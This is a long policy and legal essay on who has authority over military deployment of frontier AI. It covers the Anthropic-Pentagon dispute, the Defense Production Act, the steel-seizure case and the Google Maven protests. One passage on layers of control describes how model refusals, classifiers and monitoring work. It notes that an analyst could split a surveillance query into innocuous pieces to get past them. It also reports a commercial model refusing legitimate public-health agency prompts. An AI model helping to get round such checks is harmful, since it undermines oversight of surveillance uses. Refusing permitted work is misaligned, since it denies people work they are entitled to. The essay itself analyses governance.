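# Who has legitimate authority over the deployment of frontier AI: governments, courts, companies and their staff

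## Who claims the right to decide, and what the decisions are

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, that it wanted Claude for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from procurement. In August and September 2026, two federal courts reached different results on that finding under different statutes.

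Anthropic's dispute with the government is the best documented conflict over who has authority to decide how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are deployed. The rulings settle only part of that question. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the finding against Anthropic under section 3252, a Pentagon procurement statute that defines the risk by what "an adversary" may do (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under section 4713, whose definition covers "any person" (*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, National Law Review). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The request was still open on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive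 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) assessed its chances.

### Five decisions

"Control" of military AI involves at least five decisions, which different people make at different times. People on both sides talk about it as if it were a single decision.

A developer first decides whether to build a model, and what kind. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon has used through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Releasing a model to the public, to customers or to a selected group is a separate decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and an initiative to use it for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and was suing the government over Claude at the time.

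Another decision is which customers to serve. A private firm is ordinarily free to refuse a sale, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), an antitrust case. The Pentagon's allies do not deny this right. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, attacked the California decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute but accepted that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". Congress has made exceptions, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president require firms to put defence orders first. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon may likewise pick its own AI vendor, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude.

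If both sides want a sale, they have to agree on terms, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over theirs. The remaining decision is how to use the model in a particular operation. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

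Contract terms and operational decisions overlap, because a term signed in advance rules out some operations. But a buyer can read that term before signing and plan around it or buy elsewhere. If a commander must phone the supplier for consent, the supplier takes part in the operation itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, claimed that Anthropic had asked for this kind of role. He said its leaders had stated that officials would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

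### The claimants and their grounds

The executive bases its claim to authority on election and on the president's command of the armed forces. Donald Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Congress bases its claim on its constitutional power to fund and regulate the armed forces. Courts claim a narrower authority to make the final decision on whether everyone else has stayed within the law.

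Companies rely on ownership, freedom of contract and knowledge of their models. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave". In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices as expression. Staff hold no public office and sign no contracts with the government. They appeal to conscience and inside knowledge, and they can withhold their labour. Some also go to court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. Members of the public elect the officials and pay for the weapons, and they are the people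 watched when AI is used for surveillance.

Sorting these claims requires distinguishing power, legal authority and legitimate authority. Power is the ability to make something happen. Legal authority is a right that the law confers. A decision-maker has legitimate authority when others have good reason to accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the result.

Anthropic had legal authority to write restrictions into its agreements but very little power to enforce them, since it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model already running on Pentagon systems. When Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, contractors had every reason to take him seriously, but the California court found nothing in section 3252 that authorised such an order. Amodei argued that surveillance can also be legal without being legitimate. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance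 problem* (2026) quotes his view that where AI-driven mass surveillance is lawful, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up".

### What the Constitution allocates

The US Constitution divides authority over defence between the elected branches. Article I, section 8 gives Congress the power to declare war, to "raise and support Armies" (with appropriations limited to two years), and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Section 9 forbids any spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. Congress could therefore ban a military use of AI or refuse to fund it.

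Article II makes the president commander in chief. He directs operations through a secretary of defense who, by statute, must come from civilian life. The president's command of the forces does not automatically extend to private industry. The Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman on this point in 1952, after he seized the steel mills.

Courts can set aside acts of the other branches that breach the Constitution or a statute, a power called judicial review. In defence cases, they tend to defer to the government. The D.C. Circuit read ambiguities in section 4713 in the government's favour because of national security concerns, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court also accepted that it owed the government deference, but still found unlawful retaliation for speech.

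That finding rested on the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing people and companies for what they say. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. Both amendments restrain the government, but not a private company that compiles records of where people go.

Civilian control is the principle that the armed forces answer to elected civilian officials under law, so that an army cannot make its own policy. Hegseth applied it to a supplier when he wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The principle supports him on operations, because a company officer who directed a strike would be usurping a public office. It helps him less on the terms of a sale, because a firm that refuses an order loses a customer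 but does not break a duty, as a general would. Because the principle requires civilian officials to act under law, it also counts against a secretary who goes further than Congress has allowed.

### One request through every layer of control

Suppose a Pentagon agency has bought phone location data from a data broker. Ordinary apps collected the data from the phones of several million Americans. An analyst at the agency asks a language model to list every phone that was at two demonstrations, with the address where each phone is located overnight.

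The search is hypothetical, but such data is already bought and sold. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an analysis on the law and national security site Just Security, cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives phone location data that includes devices in the United States. Software could match such tables by name or telephone number long before language models existed. A language model can also draw on unsorted reports and posts, and an analyst can ask it open questions, such as who looks likely to attend a protest. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the military's Maven Smart System already combs through material from satellites, social media and data brokers, and integrates the language model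 Claude.

**The Constitution.** In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Both cases concerned compulsion, and federal agencies maintain that buying records is different and requires no warrant. On that reading, the analyst may proceed. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports privacy advocate Jake Laperruque's objection that, by this logic, police without a warrant for a house could pay the landlord for a spare key.

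Congress has not barred government agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, so their analysts may still use it. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill is pending. Congress has restricted bulk collection before. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress reformed the programme and later ended it. Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that Congress should legislate before it renews the government's foreign surveillance powers.

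**Executive and department policy.** These policies probably wouldn't stop an agency that wants to run the search. Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence, and the procedures under it allow the Pentagon to collect information for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so the agency needs a foreign connection. Just Security argues that recent terrorism designations of foreign groups make one easy to find. A 2024 framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency judges whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying details or reveals a "pattern of life", and then chooses its own safeguards. In June 2026 Trump replaced Joe Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with one that requires respect for civil liberties but gives no detail on how.

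**Contract.** Nothing so far has stopped the analyst, and a contract that simply allows all lawful uses would not either, because it permits whatever the earlier layers permit. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" with some additions, and *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the main clauses. The first version protected Americans' "private information", but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, that wording did not prevent the use of data from brokers. An amendment on 2 March ruled out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and explicitly named commercially acquired data. It also barred the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using the service unless they sign a new agreement.

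The amended ban covers the search for demonstrators. It is less clear whether it covers a colleague who searches a worldwide table for a foreign courier and finds Americans along the way. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* identifies "intentionally" and "deliberate" as the two words that could make the clause worthless. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but someone has to notice the breach first.

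A **usage policy** is the developer's written set of rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's rules for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Readers of the policy could disagree about whether the analyst's search counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon does not treat its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, while Amodei gave those purchases as an example of what worried him. The disagreement might never surface in practice, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means to enforce the policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a "purely contractual limit".

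**Training and monitoring.** A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable form of access. A trained refusal works even when nobody is monitoring use, but it is imprecise, because a table of coordinates may not show whose phones they came from or under what authority an agency bought them. It is unclear whether Claude Gov would refuse this particular search. If it did, Anthropic could not fix this with an ordinary software patch. It would have to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test before approving.

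Monitoring happens outside the model itself. On commercial Claude, safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes step in. On Claude Gov, they only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, and they block nothing. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, behind its own "safety stack", and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It can also update its classifiers, the programs that screen inputs and outputs, and such a classifier could stop the analyst's question. By its own account, OpenAI has kept more technical control over a running system than Anthropic ever had, even though Michael's case against Anthropic included the fear that it might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war.

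**The human operator.** The analyst can decline to ask, and a supervisor can demand a reason. But an analyst in uniform must obey lawful orders, and the Pentagon considers this one lawful. A determined analyst can also break the question into innocuous pieces or go back to older software. Someone then has to judge the answer. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. It adds that analysts may fear blame for a missed warning more than for a false one, which gives them a reason to act on a bad list.

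The government therefore reads every public rule as allowing the search, which leaves only private rules to stop it. Each private rule covers only one supplier, and some can change very quickly.

| Layer | Who sets it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Supreme Court by interpretation; Congress and the states by amendment | Years: eight passed between *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
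| Statute | Congress and the president | Months at best; the 2024 House bill stalled in the Senate |
| Executive and department policy | The president and the secretary | A day, with a signature |
| Contract | The Pentagon and the supplier | Days, as OpenAI's amendment showed |
| Usage policy | The developer, though a government customer has to agree | As fast as the two sides can agree |
| Model training | The developer | As long as a new model takes to train and test |
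| Monitoring | The developer, if it hosts the model | Almost at once in OpenAI's design; Anthropic has no such lever on Claude Gov |
| Human operator | The analyst and the chain of command | Minutes |

### Directive 3000.09

Anthropic's other restriction concerns weapons, on which the Pentagon has its own detailed policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive does not cover the analyst's search, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms.

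Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the three levels of weapon autonomy the Pentagon recognises. A human selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised weapon can select its own targets while a human watches and can halt it. Once someone activates a fully autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

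The directive's central rule is that all such weapons must be designed to allow the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or go back to the operator for instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets restarts the process.

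Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.

When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version of the directive, an official told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Like the earlier version, it does not define its main term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, pointed out. If allowed all lawful uses, the Pentagon could therefore put a frontier model into a fully autonomous weapon once the weapon had passed its tests and reviews. Anthropic's restriction ruled this out for Claude because the company considered the model not yet reliable enough. The directive also makes reliability a condition, so the two positions are closer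 than the rhetoric suggests. They differ over who judges whether a system is reliable enough.

The directive is a policy that the department can change itself. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first version in 2012, and the department changed it in 2017 and reissued it in 2023. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the department still decides what to change. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

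OpenAI maintains that its contract guards against such revisions because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. The clause on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on weapons has no date. It bars the model from independently directing weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", but the directive refers to judgment rather than control. OpenAI also cites as a protection that its models run only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument is strongest for a drone that has to work without a radio link. A weapon with a steady connection could in principle take its targets from a distant server.

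## 1940 to 1952: how the US government took control of strategic industry

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it, so authority over a private company must come from another source. During the 1940s the US government gained that authority by owning the atomic bomb and almost everything needed to make one, and by passing statutes that forced firms to fill defence orders before other work. In 1952 Harry Truman tried to take over the steel industry without a statute authorising it, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Lawyers still rely on the laws and court opinions of those years in arguments about AI.

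### Ownership: the atomic bomb

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb. The government paid for all of it, about $2 billion by the end of the war, and hid it from the public and most of Congress. Companies and universities did much of the work. The chemical company Du Pont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and charged the government its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

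This arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated. The government owns the site, the equipment and the product, and decides what the work is for. The contractor hires the staff and runs daily operations. The government keeps the plant if the contractor leaves, as it did when Du Pont gave up Hanford in 1946 and General Electric took over. Los Alamos is still federal property managed by a contractor. Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse, since the company owns Claude and the Pentagon is a customer with a working copy.

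The project's scientists had no authority over how the government used their work. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned Truman not to drop the bomb on Japan before offering it public terms of surrender, but the petition apparently did not reach him in time. The scientists had more success after the war, when Congress took up the control of atomic energy. The War Department backed a bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors, that would have let serving military officers run atomic energy. Many of the scientists lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

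McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. Congress conceded in the Act's opening section that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined", but gave the government control of nearly all of it. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The Act made private ownership of such a plant a crime. The Commission could hire contractors to run its plants, so the wartime arrangement continued in peacetime.

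The Act controlled information just as strictly. It created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whether or not they worked for the government, until the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The secrecy also shut out Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for fissile material or atomic weapons and promised the holders just compensation, in a section that the NSA reprints in *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*.

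Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran this monopoly. The military kept some influence through a liaison committee. If the committee objected to a Commission action, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. The president also decided how many weapons to hand over to the armed forces.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons did not last. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on the history of presidential control from The President and the Bomb, notes that the military had custody of nearly every weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward. The military still could not use them without the president's authority, direct or delegated. The 1946 Act had not settled who could order their use. That authority developed separately from custody, and the president kept it after the weapons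 were transferred.

The complete monopoly was also short-lived. Congress substantially rewrote the Act in 1954, as the National Academies Press appendix *The McMahon Act* records. Under the new law, *Public Law 703* (1954), private companies could own and run reactors with a federal licence, but the government kept control of weapons. The government could change or revoke a licence, and the law provided for hearings and judicial review.

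### Compulsion: the Defense Production Act

Most war industry stayed in private hands, and Congress used compulsion to direct it. A 1940 statute on military conscription let the president take over a plant whose owner refused a defence order. The War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 added broader powers over private production. Levin (2025), testifying for the Congressional Research Service, names the two War Powers Acts as the main models for the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War.

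The new Act was very broad. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history for the Army War College, lists powers to put defence contracts first, allocate materials, requisition equipment, expand plants and control wages and prices. Four of the Act's seven original parts lapsed in 1953, and Levin dates the end of the power to requisition property to 30 June of that year. The remaining parts are temporary, and as of February 2026 their latest extension ran through September.

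The U.S. Code sets out the president's surviving power to compel firms in *Priority in contracts and orders*. He may require them to accept defence orders and perform them before any others. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence.

Priority orders are routine. If the Air Force needs a radar set by 3 June, for example, its contracting officer rates the order DO-A7 under the Code of Federal Regulations. DO means that the order comes before all unrated work, and A7 stands for defence electronics. A few orders carry the higher rating DX and come before DO orders as well. The officer must also give a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), sign the order, and state on it that it is rated and that the supplier has to follow the rules.

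The supplier then has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or ten if it is rated DX. In an emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours. The supplier normally has to accept, even if its commercial orders already fill its capacity. It may not charge the Air Force more than it charges comparable customers or impose different terms. If it cannot make the radar by 3 June even by postponing other orders, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

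Once the supplier has accepted the order, it rearranges its production, but only as far as needed to meet the delivery date. If an airline's radar order conflicts with that schedule, the airline waits, even if its radar is finished and ready to ship. The airline cannot sue successfully over the delay, because the law shields a firm from liability for the effects of a rated order, as Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001) explains. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A company that buys semiconductors for the radar places its own DO-A7 order, and the chip maker must put that order first. The Air Force pays for its radar like any other buyer.

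Allocation goes further, because it lets the government decide who gets a scarce good. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. In 1953 Congress restricted the power, so that the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in that market. Donald Trump made this finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020. The restriction would matter if a president wanted to ration computer chips, but it would not stop him from ordering an AI model for the Pentagon alone.

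### Products a firm does not sell, and terms it will not drop

A priority order deals with scarcity by putting the government first in line for an existing product. The problem is different when a developer will sell an AI model only with restrictions. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written the day after Hegseth threatened to use the Act, distinguishes two demands the government might make. It could ask for the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or ask the developer to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.

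A demand for retraining is harder to defend. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that the government can make a company accept orders for things it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein draws on, argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The regulations partly support Baker, because they let a supplier turn down a rated order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of claims that vague statutes grant vast powers, and it used that approach to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

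The government has one good reply based on the text of the Defense Production Act, which defines services to include the development of critical technology. Retraining a model could count as that. Rozenshtein compares the demand for retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. Retraining would also raise the question of whether a developer's training choices are protected speech, which no court has settled.

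The case is closer when the government wants the same model on different terms. The government would argue that this is an existing product because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have not changed. The developer would argue that a model without usage restrictions is a product it does not offer anyone. Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive but thinks the broad wording on allocation somewhat favors the government.

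The developer could also argue that the regulations let it refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", so long as it does not discriminate among customers. It is arguable whether a ban on a particular use counts as a term of sale, since the phrase more naturally describes prices and credit. A ban that applies to every customer would stand a better chance than one written for the Pentagon. Anthropic's looser rules for government work would therefore be hard to defend as regular terms, but its constant ban on mass surveillance would be easier to defend.

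A supplier may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research could try to refuse an order for that model on this ground.

None of these grounds is very secure. Each applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and the Commerce Department answers to the president. The default is even stricter for allocation orders. Under the rule on *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must comply with every such order unless an exception applies. A developer that wanted lasting protection would therefore have to persuade a court that the statute itself does not authorise such orders. It would probably have to obey in the meantime, because refusal can bring criminal penalties.

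Joe Biden earlier made a milder use of the Act, relying on its information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump has since rescinded the order that required this. The precedent makes it hard to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether, but it is much weaker support for an order to change a model or its terms, because a company that reports its test results can still sell what it likes.

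### Limits: the steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, America's steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, which failed to settle it, and the union called a strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents had to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

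The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won in the district court on 30 April. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and ruled six to three for the companies on 2 June, as Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)* records.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court, in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Black found that no statute gave him that power. Two statutes allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and complained that the procedure in the Defense Production Act was too cumbersome. Black also held that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military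 authorities".

Five justices who agreed with the result wrote separate opinions, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories according to Congress's position. When Congress has authorised an act, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where events may matter more than legal theory. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts can uphold the act only by deciding that Congress has no say in the matter.

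Jackson concluded that Truman's power to seize the steel mills was at its weakest because Congress had already passed statutes on how the government could take over plants, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour emergencies. Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 in which Congress had allowed seizures, all with limits.

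The government's best precedent was Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant during a strike in June 1941. Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general at the time, refused to be bound by what he had argued as an advocate. He also thought the cases were different, because the aircraft company had direct contracts to supply the government, the plant held government property, and Congress had authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders.

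### A president orders a model without its restrictions

Suppose a president orders an AI developer to give the Pentagon its newest model with no restrictions on use, and the developer sues. Under Jackson's scheme, the developer's chances of winning depend mainly on whether Congress has authorized such an order, forbidden it, or said nothing about it.

If Congress had passed a law that plainly allows such an order, the president would have "the strongest of presumptions" behind him, and the developer would have to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. The developer could invoke the First Amendment, particularly against forced retraining. It could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, though that would get it money rather than restore its restrictions. But the parties would first dispute whether Congress had passed such a law. The government would cite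 the Defense Production Act, and the arguments about products and terms of sale would decide whether the president could claim Congress's backing.

The steel case doesn't settle whether a president can take property when Congress has been silent, because the six justices in the majority disagreed. Black and William Douglas thought that a president needed legislation to do so. Tom Clark thought that without legislation a president's power depended on how grave the emergency was. Frankfurter expressly left the question open, and Harold Burton did the same for an invasion or an imminent attack. The three dissenters would have upheld even Truman's seizure. A president might therefore win if the country were under attack and only one AI model could help, but would have a much weaker case in an ordinary dispute with one supplier, especially if a competitor sold something similar.

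However, it would be hard to establish that Congress has been silent. It has legislated on compulsory supply since 1916, and it let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953. A developer would argue, as Jackson did about steel, that Congress has already legislated on the matter. The government would answer that no one in 1953 was thinking about usage policies.

Congress might instead have refused, for example by voting down an amendment that would have let the president override a developer's restrictions. A rejected amendment is not a law, but the justices gave Congress's 1947 vote great weight, and Frankfurter treated it as equivalent to an express prohibition. The president would then have to show that he alone has power over supplying the forces with software. That argument is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies. Jackson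 wrote that the president is not also "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

He gave the president far more latitude to command the armed forces, at least against foreign enemies. This matters if the Pentagon already holds a copy of the model. A president who tells an intelligence unit to use that copy in a way the contract forbids is giving an order to his own forces, not seizing a company's plant, and the developer's complaint would mainly be breach of contract.

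### What carries over to AI

The steel case applies best to frontier AI. It concerned private companies, private property and a product that the armed forces badly needed, and the Court still required the president to find his authority in law. AI developers with defence contracts look a little more like North American Aviation than like the steel companies. But a developer that insists on restrictions written into its contract is honouring that contract, whereas the 1940 statute dealt with owners who refused to supply.

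Government ownership of nuclear technology is a poor model for frontier AI. The government paid for the bomb and kept it secret from the start, so in 1946 Congress mostly put existing government control into law. Private investors have paid for frontier models, and companies sell them to millions of customers. A federal monopoly, an idea revived by current proposals for publicly owned AI, would require the government to buy or take working businesses and compensate their owners. It would also be harder to maintain than the nuclear monopoly, because model weights can be copied and much of the research is already published, while plutonium comes out of large plants in quantities that inspectors can weigh. The licensing system of 1954 is a closer fit, because Congress designed it for private owners.

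The national laboratories offer a more modest precedent. The government could own the computers and a model trained for military use, and pay a university or a company to run them, as it does with the laboratory at Los Alamos. It would then set the terms of use without overriding anyone's contract. It would still need people willing to do the work, and it could do little to compel them, because Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power. A rated order can bind a company but can't stop the researchers who know how to retrain its model from resigning.

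## 2018 to 2024: employee protest and the first company rules on military use

In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract, and about a dozen resigned over it. Google let the contract lapse and published rules on which military work it would accept. Other AI companies wrote their own restrictions. By early 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their rules to allow more military or intelligence work.

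### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. People labelled objects in thousands of still images, and engineers used the images to train software to pick out similar objects in new footage. An analyst then decided what the software had found. By December 2017 intelligence analysts were using Maven in the campaign against Islamic State.

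Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a push by Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. The software was meant to search drone video from Iraq and Syria and flag images for a person to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that Google called it a small, "non-offensive" deal to provide open-source software. That description fit the software, but a commander could still use a flagged image to plan a strike.

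The news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept reported Google's Maven contract in March 2018, and staff began to circulate a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, that opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They demanded that Google cancel its part in Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). More than 3,100 employees had signed by 4 April. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the total at about 4,000.

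Engadget reported "dozens" of resignations, but The Intercept (2018) counted nearly a dozen and Castelino a dozen, so the number was probably about a dozen. Either way, very few of the people who signed were prepared to leave.

Some academics supported the protest because Google serves people in many countries. The philosopher Peter Asaro asked whether a global company "with intimate access to the lives of billions" should bolster one country's military dominance. Most of Google's users live outside the United States and cannot vote for the officials who command American forces. An election gives those officials authority over American defence policy, but it is a weaker reason for a user in Iraq to accept their decisions than for an American.

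On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company. The Intercept noted that Google did not promise to refuse other military AI work.

Six days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. But he wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The staff had won their first demand, although Google served out the contract, but they had won only part of their second. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and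 that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

Pentagon officials who criticised Google mostly focused on the consequences of its decision. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, said the software might save American lives. He also objected that Google had opened an AI centre in China while turning the Pentagon away. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint about China.

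Executives at other technology companies made the democratic argument more directly. When some Microsoft employees objected in 2019 to an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, wrote in its 2020 share prospectus that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but not about what justice requires. Both companies were selling to the Pentagon, so both men had a commercial reason to make this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

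I think the argument works against engineers who want to decide what the armed forces may do.

The signatories of the Google letter asked only that their own employer stay out, which left the Pentagon free to hire someone else. The objection would be stronger if every capable supplier refused together, because the suppliers would then be deciding what the military could have.

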